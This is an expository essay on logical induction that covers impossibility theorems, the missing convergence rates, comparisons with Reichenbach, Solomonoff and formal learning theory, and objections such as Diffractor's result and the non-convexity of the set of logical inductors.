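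No computable reasoner can have prices that tend to a dollar for every true sentence of arithmetic and to zero for every false one. Suppose one did, and let λ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price does not eventually stay above 50 cents. Arithmetic can express λ because a program computes the prices. If λ is true, its price tends to a dollar and so eventually stays above 50 cents, which makes λ false. If λ is false, its price tends to zero, which makes λ true. Mercier and colleagues reach the same conclusion from Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. A logical inductor with true axioms avoids the contradiction because its limit belief in λ is neither 0 nor 1.

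Mercier and colleagues also proved that any reasoner who considers only worlds where the numbers are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies Gaifman's condition. This helps explain why logical inductors don't satisfy it. Their limit beliefs are spread over all the worlds consistent with the axioms, and some of those worlds contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. In such a world, Peano arithmetic may count as inconsistent because a "proof" of a contradiction has one of these extra numbers as its position in the list of proofs. Checking ordinary proofs one at a time will never rule that out.

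### Truths that the reasoner would disbelieve

The strong form of Gaifman's condition is demanding, so a critic might want certainty only about Π₁ sentences, as the thirteenth desideratum does, and accept less than full coherence. Will Sawin and Abram Demski had already addressed this weaker demand at a MIRI research workshop in 2013. Their result concerns Π₂ sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that …", like the claim that a certain program eventually returns an output for every input. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a reasoner who converges to certainty about true Π₁ sentences, and whose beliefs are coherent in a few plausible ways, must assign "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" to some short, true Π₂ sentences.

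For example, let β be the self-referential sentence "β costs less than one cent on infinitely many days", and suppose that the prices are computable and converge.

If β were false, then from some day m onward it would always cost at least one cent. The claim "from day m onward, β costs at least one cent" would be a true Π₁ sentence, so the reasoner would become certain of it. But that claim implies that β is false, so a coherent reasoner's price for β would tend to zero and fall below one cent, which contradicts the claim. β must therefore be true. Its price then falls below one cent infinitely often, and since the price converges, the reasoner in the limit gives a true sentence a probability of at most 1 percent. The same argument works for a hundredth of a cent, or any smaller positive amount, with a sentence barely longer than β.

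Garrabrant and colleagues describe the 2013 result as a conflict between four desiderata: computable approximability, non-dogmatism, Gaifman inductivity and a very weak form of coherence. Anyone who insists on Gaifman inductivity has to give up one of the other three. Marcus Hutter and colleagues, who argued for Gaifman inductivity in 2013, defined a probability distribution over sentences that no program can even approximate. Garrabrant and colleagues kept computability and gave up Gaifman inductivity, which seems the better choice for a theory of what limited reasoners should believe.

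These theorems justify a logical inductor in not becoming certain of C, but not in ending up with a very low probability for it. Because the axioms don't settle C, some logical inductor ends up about 99% sure that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, even though every instance of C is confirmed. A stricter definition could require a limiting probability of at least 90% for C, or for every sentence in a chosen finite list of true sentences, because those sentences could be added to the axioms.

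### Constraints on a single day

An impossibility theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and people have found ways around some of the theorems in this field. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, an online post, proved that someone who chooses which proofs to reveal can push certain computable probabilities as far up or down as she likes. Learning that A implies B tends to lower the probability of A and raise that of B, so she can keep lowering A's probability by proving one consequence after another. For example, hearing about the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one ball is cut up and reassembled into two, may make people doubt the axiom of choice. A later post, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, described probabilities that can't be manipulated this way. They are assigned as if nature revealed sentences at random. Any undecided sentence might be revealed next, so its probability always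 stays above a fixed floor and below a fixed ceiling, whatever order the proofs arrive in. This limits what the reasoner may believe at every stage, which the logical induction criterion doesn't do.

No computable reasoner can be fully coherent on any one day, because, as Mercier and colleagues proved, no program can compute probabilities that are coherent over Peano arithmetic. If one could, another program could go through all sentences in order and add either the sentence or its negation to a list, always keeping the probability of the whole list above zero. At least one of the two choices would always be possible, and the program could find it by computing the probabilities more and more accurately. The resulting list would be consistent and would settle every question in arithmetic, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list. *Thoughts on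 Logical Dutch Book Arguments* adds that no computable function gives every logical truth probability 1 and every contradiction 0, so any bets a reasoner makes must rely on approximations.

A reasoner can still be coherent with what has been proved so far. LIA could restrict its daily search to prices that are weighted averages of the worlds still plausible that day. Each published sentence would then cost exactly a dollar, and φ and "not φ" would add up to a dollar whenever both were on LIA's list for the day. Brouwer's theorem still guarantees suitable prices within this range. It applies to the map that moves prices in the direction of the traders' demand and then to the nearest point in the allowed range. This map leaves some point unchanged, and at those prices the mixture of traders can't gain in any plausible world. The rest of the proof that LIA meets the criterion is unchanged.

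So there are logical inductors that never pay a dollar for "0 = 1" once its refutation is out.

### Rates for some sentences

The theorem about timetables rules out a single computable rate for all theorems, but not rates for narrower classes. Sometimes one can compute in advance how long a proof will be, as with the claim that a program gives a certain output within a million steps. One then knows a day by which the deductive process will have published the proof, and a reasoner who always assigns probability 1 to published sentences will believe the claim by then.

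Guaranteed learning rates faster than the deductive process would be more useful. When an efficient program lists theorems, a logical inductor learns to price the nth one near a dollar by day n, but that result doesn't give a date after which the prices stay above, say, 95 cents. The impossibility proof doesn't rule out a computable date for a particular list of this kind, or an inductor that learns common patterns much faster than LIA.

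Another kind of guarantee limits how often a price can swing, without giving the date of the last swing. LIA has such a guarantee because each trader's profits are capped. Suppose a trader holds at most one share of φ. It starts buying when the price falls below 45 cents and owns a full share by the time the price reaches 40 cents. It starts selling when the price rises above 55 cents and has sold everything by the time the price reaches 60 cents. Each round trip earns at least 10 cents. If this trader is twentieth on LIA's list, starts on day 20 and has a budget of one dollar, its total gain stays below $6,291,456, so from day 20 on, the price of φ can climb from below 40 cents to above 60 cents at most about 63 million times.

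A program can compute a bound like this for any sentence and any gap between prices, but no program can compute the date of the last swing in every case. If a program could do that, it could also compute the limit beliefs to any accuracy, and by the theorem of Mercier and colleagues no program can compute coherent probabilities over Peano arithmetic.

The same pattern appears in the theory of martingales, which describe a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A standard proof that these fortunes converge also counts how often they rise from a low value to a high one. For the related cases of favorable and unfavorable games, *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) notes that computable rates of convergence are generally impossible without extra assumptions, but that one can still extract other uniform bounds. One such bound, called metastability, takes any length of time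 one chooses and gives a date by which the fortune must have stayed nearly steady for that long, though it may move again later. The limit on LIA's swings gives something similar. The criterion alone gives much less, because it guarantees only that the number of swings is finite.

Garrabrant and colleagues expected a tradeoff between how much an inductor computes each day and how quickly its beliefs settle, but they left open how to measure it. LIA's running time isn't well defined until someone fixes the order in which it lists traders and tries prices. As of late 2026, no published theorem seems to give an explicit convergence rate for logical inductors, even for a restricted class of sentences. Work on related theories has also relied on limits. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which evaluates agents by their choices, includes a theorem about options whose payoffs look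 like fair coin tosses to any efficient observer. An agent that could always take such an option earns at least one half per round on average, but only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, presents logical induction without any rates. Levine does ask for explicit figures for a related result, Löb's theorem, which says that if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ. Levine asks how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given the length of the proof of that conditional, and writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn an argument about what is possible into "a budget".

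## Is a promise about the long run worth anything now?

Nearly everything Garrabrant and colleagues proved about logical inductors concerns what happens eventually, and no program can compute, for every theorem, how long an inductor will take to become confident in it. Philosophers have argued about the value of long-run guarantees since the 1930s, when Hans Reichenbach used one to defend ordinary induction.

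### Reichenbach's rule and its rivals

David Hume argued in the 18th century that nobody can show, without circular reasoning, that the future will resemble the past. Reichenbach accepted this and offered a more modest defense of what philosophers now call the straight rule: if a fraction f of the cases so far had some property, we should posit that the long-run fraction will be close to f. To posit something is to act on it without claiming to know that it is true, as one does when betting on a horse.

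The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his argument. If the fraction settles on a limit as the cases go on, the straight rule comes within any chosen distance of that limit after finitely many cases and stays there. If the fraction doesn't settle, there is no limit for any method to find. So the straight rule finds the limit if any method can.

But many other rules also find the long-run frequency. One can add a correction to the straight rule that shrinks to zero as the number of cases grows. For a coin that has landed heads in a fraction f of n tosses, one such rival estimates the long-run frequency of heads as f + (1 − 2f)/n. The two rules compare as follows over five tosses.

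| Toss | Outcome | Straight rule | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Heads | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Tails | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| 4 | Tails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | Heads | 3/5 | 14/25 |

After a single toss that lands heads, the straight rule estimates the long-run frequency of heads as 1, and the rival estimates it as 0. But after n tosses their estimates differ by at most 1/n, so they converge to the same limit. Other rules differ greatly from the straight rule for the first million tosses and then agree with it. For any evidence so far and any estimate, some convergent rule gives that estimate.

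Wesley Salmon is the usual source for this objection. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* (1991), he acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers. Reichenbach knew about the rival rules and recommended the straight rule because it is the simplest to use, but its convenience is no reason to expect its predictions to come true.

Salmon himself had tried to rescue the straight rule. In a 1963 paper, *On Vindicating Induction* (online 2022), he argued that its rivals lead to contradictions if we require that estimates for exclusive outcomes add up properly and don't depend on the language we use to describe the outcomes. Suppose we distinguish two kinds of tails, according to which way the coin is pointing. The estimates given by the rival in the table then add up to 1 + 1/n across the three outcomes. Changing the 2 in its formula to a 3 repairs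 the total, but then after two heads in four tosses the estimate for heads drops from 1/2 to 3/8, merely because we have two words for tails. Conditions of this kind still allow some silly rules, such as one that uses only the first toss until the millionth, and from then on uses all the tosses so far.

Logical inductors have the same freedom. Take a slow program that has output 0, 1 or 2 on every input so far, and let φ be the claim that it will do so on the next input. Suppose a logical inductor A will price φ at 99 cents tomorrow. Let B have the same prices as A on every day except tomorrow, when it prices φ at zero. Changing one day's prices never affects whether a market meets the criterion, so B is a logical inductor too. A and B converge to the same belief in every sentence, but tomorrow they disagree almost completely about φ.

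The criterion requires more than convergence, so it differs from Reichenbach's argument, which allows any correction that shrinks to zero, however slowly. Suppose a reasoner prices an already proved sentence at 1 − 1/n dollars on day n. Her price converges to a dollar, but a trader that buys one share a day gains 1/n dollars on day n, and the total 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so she is not a logical inductor. Even a shortfall of 2⁻ⁿ dollars is too much, since a trader can buy 2ⁿ shares on day n and make a dollar every day. The criterion therefore requires prices of proved sentences to converge quickly once they start, but sets no limit on how late they can start.

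### Convergence as a minimum standard

The best-known reply to any long-run guarantee is John Maynard Keynes's remark that "In the long run we are all dead." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two defenses. Clark Glymour argues that a method that succeeds in the short run also succeeds in the long run, so failure in the long run is enough to rule a method out. Franz Huber compares convergence to logical consistency. Beliefs are consistent if they are all true together in at least one logically possible world. We live in only one of those worlds, but we still want our beliefs to be consistent because that is a minimum requirement for being right about ours.

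Glymour's argument works only if success means reaching the truth and then keeping it. A market that follows LIA for 10¹⁰⁰ days and then prices a proved sentence at 60 cents forever would serve everyone now alive exactly as well as LIA does, but it fails the criterion. A market whose prices are nonsense for 10¹⁰⁰ days and match LIA's afterward meets the criterion, though it would be useless to all of them. So the criterion is at most a minimum standard for methods that someone intends to follow forever, not a minimum standard of usefulness for people with finite lives.

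Formal learning theory uses convergence as its basic test of a method of inquiry. It grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly is one of its main defenders among philosophers. *Learning Theory and the Philosophy of Science* (Kelly, Schulte and Juhl 1997, online 2022) compares it with other accounts of induction.

The long-run test can rule out some methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time. Until a counterexample turns up, a bold method says that all ravens are black, and a skeptical method gives no opinion. If all ravens are black, the skeptical method never gives the right answer, so it fails the test. Schulte recounts in *Means-Ends Epistemology* (1999) that Putnam used the same standard to argue that Rudolf Carnap's measures of how well evidence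 confirms a hypothesis were not the best means of converging to the truth.

Salmon thought that convergence couldn't provide definite advice for today. Learning theorists answer him by adding a goal, which is to converge with as few changes of mind as possible. Suppose that an ornithologist has seen only black ravens and concludes that a nonblack one exists. If she keeps seeing only black ravens, she must eventually change her mind, or she won't converge. A white raven may then appear and force her to change it again. The bold method is to believe that all ravens are black until a nonblack one appears, and it never needs more than one change. So after a run of black ravens, anyone who shares this goal may say that all ravens are black or withhold judgment, but may not say that a nonblack one exists.

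Unfortunately, the same remedy can give bad advice about mathematics. Suppose the question is whether φ is a theorem. A proof would settle it, but a search that hasn't found a proof leaves it open, just as a run of black ravens doesn't rule out a white one. A method that guesses "yes" early may have to retract when no proof turns up, and retract again when one does. To keep changes of mind to a minimum, one should say "no", or nothing, until the proof arrives. But the point of a theory of logical uncertainty is to say what to believe before then. (If the question is instead whether every sentence on a long list is a theorem, and each can be settled by a calculation, the same goal favors generalizing from those already proved. So the advice depends on how one frames the question.)

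### Bayesians, universal predictors and the first guess

Bayesians have long-run theorems of their own. In one, a Bayesian updates piece by piece on evidence that would eventually settle whether a hypothesis is true. She is certain that her probability for the hypothesis will tend to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. In another, two Bayesians who agree about which events have probability zero are both certain that their opinions will converge.

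Neither theorem limits what she may believe today. Suppose she starts out 99% sure that a coin will land heads a thousand times and tails after that, and spreads the remaining 1% over all the other possibilities. Both theorems apply to her, yet after a thousand heads she will be almost certain that the next toss will be tails.

Critics have also questioned the phrase "by her own lights". Glymour pointed out in 1980 that the first theorem shows that a Bayesian is sure she will find the truth, not that she will find it. She gives probability zero to the data streams that would fool her, but the zero comes from her own starting beliefs. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Gordon Belot argued that by another standard way of measuring size, those streams can be overwhelmingly common. The theorems about logical inductors are better in this respect, because a logical inductor's price for every theorem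 tends to a dollar whatever probability the inductor gives to its own success.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction gives a stronger guarantee, a finite limit on total error. His predictor mixes the forecasts of all computer programs, giving a program of length K bits a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. If such a program generates the sequence of bits being predicted, the predictor gives that sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ, however long the sequence is. This probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each bit in turn. Whenever it gives the bit that actually comes next a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most K times, or 1,000 times for a 1,000-bit program. For sources that involve chance, Solomonoff proved a similar bound on the expected total of the squared errors.

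Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved a related result for a version of the theory in which programs can consult an imaginary device about the likely output of other programs that use it. On any data, a competing hypothesis can outscore the predictor by at most a fixed amount, proportional to the length of the hypothesis's description. Kusum also covers rules that predict only some of the data, such as the rule that every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even that rule. Patterns in mathematics are often partial too, and a trader can bet on one list of sentences while ignoring everything else.

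A program's length depends on the programming language (technically, the choice of universal machine). Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be enormous. Someone could design a language in which a one-bit program prints a thousand zeros followed by ones forever, while every other program needs a million-bit header. After a thousand zeros, a predictor based on this language gives a 1 as the next bit with near certainty. It will recover if it is wrong, but the guarantee allows a million more mistakes. LIA has a similar weakness, since the limit on a trader's profits depends on the trader's place in the list.

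The choice of language does more damage when a predictor is used to choose actions. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, uses a predictor like Solomonoff's to pick the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for almost any computable policy, or rule for choosing actions, there are languages in which AIXI begins nearly certain that departing from the policy will lead to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy, even a lazy one, as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from it. It never finds out that its belief was false, whereas a bad forecaster sees the next bit whatever it predicts. The paper also proves that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some, so this kind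 of optimality can't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

Reichenbach's argument also has a modern successor that comes with a bound on errors. One objection to Reichenbach is that in a chaotic world a clairvoyant might predict well where induction fails. He answered that an inductive reasoner would notice the clairvoyant's record and follow her, but he didn't show how. Gerhard Schurz has since worked this out as "meta-induction", which weights other methods by their past success. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi 2025) explains that meta-induction's success rate after n rounds trails that of the best available method by at most √(m/n), where m depends on the number of methods. If m is 10, the gap is at most 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100,000, whatever the world is like.

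Bakshi objects that this still doesn't tell us what to predict next. For every method with a good record, there are others that give the same predictions up to today but different ones for tomorrow. Schurz would exclude these as needlessly complex, but Bakshi replies that preferring simple methods is itself an assumption about the world.

I think the standard behind that objection is too high. A method that can learn from experience must sometimes be wrong, so no guarantee could fix the right answer to each question in advance. But it is reasonable to want a limit on the total number of mistakes. Solomonoff's predictor has such a limit relative to a programming language, meta-induction has one relative to a set of methods, and LIA has one relative to a list of traders. The logical induction criterion sets no limit, since a market can make any finite number of mistakes and still satisfy it.

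### Why statisticians trust large samples

Mercier and colleagues think that Keynes's quip dismisses long-run results too quickly, because science relies on them all the time. Many statistical methods are exactly right only for infinite samples, but researchers apply them to finite ones because they know how fast the errors shrink. For example, if tosses of a coin are independent and have the same probability of heads, then after 1,000 tosses there is less than a 1.4% chance that the observed fraction of heads differs from that probability by five percentage points or more. Reichenbach assumed only that the fraction has a limit, so the straight rule on its own gives no such bound.

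Mercier and colleagues then consider probabilities that are only limit computable. A program can produce estimates that converge to such a probability, but nobody can tell at any stage how close the latest estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that without convergence rates, such probabilities are "wholly unsatisfying" and no more useful to finite beings than probabilities that arithmetic can't define at all. Conditional probabilities don't help, because the ratio of two limit-computable numbers is again only limit computable.

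They don't discuss logical inductors, but a logical inductor's limit beliefs fit the description, because its daily prices form a computable sequence that converges to those beliefs. So their argument counts against using the theorems about limit beliefs, such as the theorem that these beliefs are coherent, as a reason to trust today's prices.

The objection has less force against theorems about the daily prices themselves, which are more than approximations of the limit beliefs. If φ says that a particular remote digit of pi is a 7, the limit belief in φ is 0 or 1, but 10% is the sensible price until somebody can compute the digit. So a reasoner may be reasoning well even when its price is far from the limit.

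### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

The best defense of logical induction is on this point. A reasoner could give every sentence a probability of zero, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence's probability to 1 when she finds its proof. Her probability Pₙ(φ) would tend to 1 for each theorem φ as the days go by, but she would never anticipate a theorem before finding its proof.

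Garrabrant and colleagues rule her out with a theorem they call Provability Induction, the general form of the earlier result about the slow program. For any list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that an efficient program can write down, a logical inductor's prices satisfy

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1.

The difference is that the sentence now changes with the day. In a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, plain convergence concerns what happens far along each row, while Provability Induction concerns the diagonal. Suppose the proof of the nth theorem, φₙ, appears on day 2ⁿ. The cautious reasoner's price on the diagonal is always zero, so a trader can buy φₙ for nothing on day n and collect a dollar when the proof appears. A logical inductor's price on the diagonal approaches a dollar, even though on day 100 the proof of the hundredth theorem is about 10³⁰ days away.

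The inductor also eventually learns the pattern at two sentences a day, or at any other polynomial pace. If an efficient program can list the theorems, it can also list every second one, or the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and so on, and Provability Induction applies to those lists too. A companion theorem shows that, for all large enough n, the price of φₙ stays close to a dollar on day n and every day after.

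Another theorem, Preemptive Learning, covers lists whose answers no efficient method can predict. Suppose the price of the nth sentence on an efficient list will reach at least 10 cents on day n or later. Then for large enough n, the price is already at least about 10 cents on day n. So a logical inductor can't keep underpricing these sentences on day n and raising their prices later.

These results show that a long-run guarantee is useful for more than questions that proofs have already settled, since the inductor is eventually right about infinitely many questions while they are still open. But they don't meet Salmon's objection, because Provability Induction holds for both A and B, the two inductors that disagree about the slow program's next output.

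Garrabrant and colleagues say that an inductor learns such a pattern "in a timely manner", but this too is an asymptotic guarantee, and the day N after which the diagonal prices stay close to a dollar can be arbitrarily late. The theorem also guarantees nothing about any single sentence. A conjecture that interests a mathematician may be seventh on one efficient list and billionth on another, and may come before N on either.

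We can calculate how long LIA can keep making a simple mistake, and the answer depends heavily on how soon the proofs arrive. Suppose first that the deductive process publishes each theorem on the list the day after LIA prices it. A trader starts with a dollar on day 20. When the day's theorem costs 50 cents or less, it buys as many shares as it has dollars. At higher prices it buys fewer, down to none at 60 cents. Its money grows by at least half each time the price is 50 cents or less. If this trader is twentieth on LIA's list and has a budget of one dollar, its total gain must stay below $6,291,456. Since 1.5³⁹ is more than 7 million, LIA can price the day's theorem at 50 cents or less on at most 38 days from day 20 onward.

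Now suppose the nth theorem isn't proved until day 2ⁿ. The trader buys on day 20 and has to wait until day 1,048,576 to learn that its shares are good. If it then reinvests, the next proof arrives on a day whose number has more than 315,000 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader could profit faster than the ones in their proofs. But until some proof arrives, a trader with a limited budget can at most double its money on shares that cost 50 cents. When theorems are harder to prove, believing them early is more impressive, but LIA may also take longer to start doing so.

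## Does the criterion condemn beliefs that look reasonable?

A reasoner who held a logical inductor's limit beliefs from the first day, and never changed them, would fail the logical induction criterion. A researcher who posts as Diffractor proved this in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*. Yet these ought to be the inductor's best beliefs, since they are coherent and give every theorem a probability of 1. The average of two logical inductors can also fail the criterion. In both cases the criterion seems to forbid something reasonable, which would count against it more than any gap would.

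### A trader that beats the final beliefs

Diffractor's proof needs an endless list of yes-or-no questions that the axioms leave open. For each m, there are 2^m possible sets of answers to the first m questions. Write a sentence for each set, so that exactly one of the 2^m sentences is true. Gödel's incompleteness theorem supplies suitable questions for any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic. (Diffractor's own example used the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. A reply noted that those questions aren't independent, because the consistency of a stronger theory implies that of a weaker one, and suggested self-referential sentences instead.)

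The prices of the 2^m sentences must add up to a dollar, since otherwise a simpler trader could profit from the same inconsistency every day. So the cheapest sentence costs at most 2^(−m) dollars. Diffractor's trader works through the sentences for m = 1, then m = 2, and so on. Each day it spends a dollar on one sentence, and the next day it sells the shares back. Because prices never change, it always recovers its dollar.

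By day 2,046 the trader has covered every sentence up to m = 10, and on at least one day it held 1,024 or more shares of a sentence that no proof will ever refute. In some plausible world those shares were worth at least $1,024, so the trader was ahead by at least $1,023. By m = 20 that lead is over a million dollars. The trader exploits the market because it never risks more than one dollar and its possible gains have no limit.

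An inductor whose prices are still moving can avoid being exploited by this trader, because shares bought for a dollar may sell for less the next day. Diffractor concluded that the criterion restricts both the limit and how prices move toward it.

Limit beliefs could never have met the criterion, because a market has to be computable and they aren't. But the same problem arises with computable prices. Suppose a machine tosses a coin every day, the deductive process never reveals the results, and a reasoner always prices any particular run of m results at 2^(−m) dollars. She treats the coin as fair, which seems sensible.

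A trader can exploit her without selling anything back. On day k it buys 2^k shares of "the first 2k tosses all land heads" at 4^(−k) dollars each. It buys two shares at 25 cents, then four at 6.25 cents, then eight at about 1.6 cents, so it spends 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, and the total stays below a dollar. After ten days the trader owns 2,046 shares, and each is worth a dollar in the plausible worlds where the first 20 tosses all land heads.

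There is a good case for the criterion in the coin example. The probability she gives to a run of heads shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, so she gives zero probability to the coin always landing heads. She also gives zero probability to it alternating forever. She is permanently certain, without proof, that the coin follows no simple pattern. By contrast, the probability that a logical inductor assigns in the limit to the first m tosses all landing heads stays above some fixed positive number, however large m is.

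This defense doesn't work for the limit beliefs, which already give positive probability to every sequence of answers that a program can produce. Diffractor's trader can make its unlimited gains only in worlds whose answers no program could list. Diffractor suggested that demanding protection in worlds that are "impossible to name" may be unreasonable, and that seems right.

### Gains that nobody can collect

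Garrabrant and colleagues explain the criterion informally by saying that no efficient strategy with finite risk tolerance "earns unbounded profits". But Diffractor's trader earns nothing, because it starts each day with shares that it can sell for exactly what it paid, and no share ever pays out, since the axioms never settle the sentences. It exploits the market only because the definition of exploitation counts what a trader's holdings would be worth in the most favorable plausible world.

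The same rule condemns some reasoners who are learning perfectly well. Take the slow program that has always output 0, 1 or 2, and suppose that the deductive process confirms each day's output the day after. A Bayesian starts out giving a probability of one half to the hypothesis that the program always behaves this way. She gives the other half to the hypothesis that it behaves with some unknown frequency, all frequencies being equally likely. If the program has behaved every time so far, her price on day n for "it will behave today" is

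1 − 1/(n + 1)².

That is 75 cents on day 1 and about 99.99 cents by day 100. In fact, the program always behaves.

Suppose a trader bets against the program on days 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, buying 2^k shares of "it will misbehave today" at 4^(−k) dollars each on day 2^k − 1. The costs are the same as in the coin example, so the total again stays below a dollar. On day 1,023 the trader buys 1,024 shares. Until the next day's proof arrives, the trader is ahead by more than $1,000 in a plausible world where the program misbehaves. The proof then shows that the program behaved, which makes the shares worthless.

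This trader loses every bet it makes, yet by the definition it exploits her. But no trader that starts with a dollar and bets only what it has on these outputs can ever have more than two dollars. Every such bet is fair by her probabilities, so by those probabilities the trader's expected wealth at the end of any day is a dollar. She gives a probability of at least one half to what actually happens, so if the trader had more than two dollars in that case, its expected wealth would be more than a dollar.

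The trouble extends beyond her particular formula. Take any list of theorems that an efficient program can write down, where the nth is still unproved on day n. Suppose a program could compute, for every margin, a date after which the price of the day's theorem is always within that margin of a dollar. A trader could use those dates to choose days when bets against the theorems are cheap enough, and it would exploit the market in the same way. So although a logical inductor's prices for such theorems tend to a dollar, no program can compute such dates for every margin. The lack of a computable convergence rate here comes from the way the definition counts gains.

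### Counting only what a trader makes

Diffractor's post offers two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. The first requires a trader to have unlimited gains in a set of worlds that has positive probability under some suitable distribution over worlds. The second requires the value of the trader's holdings to tend to infinity in some world. Diffractor's trader fails the second requirement, because in any one world it is usually down a dollar and only occasionally far ahead.

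Neither change alone stops the criterion from condemning the limit beliefs. The first is not enough because those beliefs give some probability to the hypothesis that the answers come from tosses of a fair coin, under which every particular infinite sequence has probability zero. Diffractor's trader eventually bets on every finite set of answers, so it has occasional huge gains in almost all of the worlds this hypothesis allows, and together those worlds have positive probability. Against the second change, a reply to the post sketches a trader that buys and holds. It spends 2^(−n) dollars on the nth of a series of ever stronger claims, where a share of the nth claim costs at most 2^(−n) dollars, so it gets at least one share of each. If all the claims are true, its holdings grow without limit. The reply omits the details of making the trader continuous, treating them as routine.

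With both changes together, the criterion no longer rules out the limit beliefs, if those beliefs also supply the probabilities of worlds. If a trader that can never lose more than a dollar starts with a dollar, its wealth is never negative. At constant, coherent prices every trade is fair, so the trader's average wealth over all worlds, weighted by those probabilities, is a dollar every day. The average couldn't stay at a dollar if the trader's wealth tended to infinity throughout a set of worlds with positive probability.

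However, this repair also lets some reasoners pass who should fail. Someone who prices an undecidable sentence φ at zero forever also gives zero probability to every world where φ is true, so a trader could take any number of free shares of φ and still not count as exploiting her. Taking the probabilities of worlds from an outside source would avoid this, but then whether a reasoner passes would depend on which source one chooses.

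People have disagreed about how much the result counts against the criterion. In an online exchange in June 2021, one commenter called it "pretty troubling". Another replied that it was "puzzling but far from damning" and suggested that it seems bad only because people expect updates to lead toward a state of maximal knowledge. Logical inductors fit that expectation in another way, since they come to trust their future opinions more than their present ones. In August 2026, a commenter in another discussion gave Diffractor's result as the reason for abandoning logical induction, but admitted to giving up on ideas rather easily.

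The 2021 reply also describes unpublished work on a weaker criterion, and credits Sam Eisenstat, another logical induction researcher, with most of the proof. Under this criterion, a trader must actually make money to count as exploiting a market. Constant beliefs can then satisfy it, including the limit beliefs of a logical inductor.

The original definition applies to prices for a single deductive process. The universal version applies to a method for turning whatever has been published so far into prices, and the method has to meet the criterion on every deductive process. According to a theorem reported in the reply, any method that meets the weaker criterion on every deductive process also meets the original one. If so, the weaker criterion lets in no new reasoners when this generality is required.

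The Bayesian who watches the slow program shows why universality matters. If traders must make money, the bets against the program no longer count against her. But suppose the deductive process had instead reported a program that behaves on odd days and misbehaves on even ones. She would rule out the hypothesis that it always behaves, settle on a frequency near one half, and price good behavior at about 50 cents every day. A trader that bought on odd days and sold on even ones would make about 50 cents a day in money it could spend. So her method fails the universal test under either criterion, this time for a good reason, because she never notices an obvious pattern.

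According to the reply, the 2016 paper was wrong to focus on success against one deductive process, because logical induction is interesting only because it is universal. A reasoner built for one process can have the answers programmed in and learn nothing. The theory could easily require universality, since LIA takes the deductive process as an input and the proof that it works covers all of them. The reply's author was less sure that the paper should have used the weaker criterion, but saw no intuitive reason to prefer the stricter one.

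All this rests on a theorem whose author stated it from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. A reader later asked whether anyone had written it up, and the answer was "not yet". Another commenter described the result more briefly, as the two criteria agreeing about every computable reasoner, but added that this description was not quite adequate. It can't be quite right, because the constant prices for the hidden coin are computable and fail the original criterion, yet nobody could ever make money from them.

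If the theorem holds, it answers much of the worry about Diffractor's result. Final, coherent beliefs would be good beliefs, as intuition suggests, and the original definition would be too strict about them. But correcting the definition would not change which methods succeed on every deductive process, and those are the methods an account of learning needs. Without a published proof, critics can reasonably keep counting the limit beliefs against the 2016 definition.

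### Two good reasoners and their average

Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor. Garrabrant proved that it isn't, in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.)

The proof starts with any logical inductor A and a sentence for each day n:

φₙ: "A's price for φₙ on day n is below 50 cents."

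A can't do well on these sentences. Its price for φₙ on day n tends to the threshold of 50 cents, as any logical inductor's would for sentences like these about its own prices.

Anyone else can find out whether φₙ is true by running A and looking at the price. Suppose this takes f(n) steps, where f(n) may grow much faster than any polynomial in n. Garrabrant builds a second inductor, B, in the same way as LIA but with a larger pool of traders that includes every trader running in time polynomial in f(n). Some of these traders can compute A's price and bet accordingly, so B's price for φₙ on day n tends to a dollar when φₙ is true and to zero when it is false. B is a logical inductor because its pool also includes all the ordinary efficient traders.

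On later days, the average of the two prices is close to one of two values:

| | A's price | B's price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| φₙ is true | about 50 cents | about $1 | about 75 cents |
| φₙ is false | about 50 cents | about 0 | about 25 cents |

A trader can now infer the answer from the average. It buys a share when the price is near 75 cents and sells one when the price is near 25 cents, waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence, then repeats this with a new sentence. Each round earns about 25 cents, or about $250 after a thousand rounds. The trader doesn't have to run A, so it can be efficient even if A is very slow. It can also meet the continuity requirement, because the price eventually stays away from the middle of the range, where the trader would have to switch from buying to selling.

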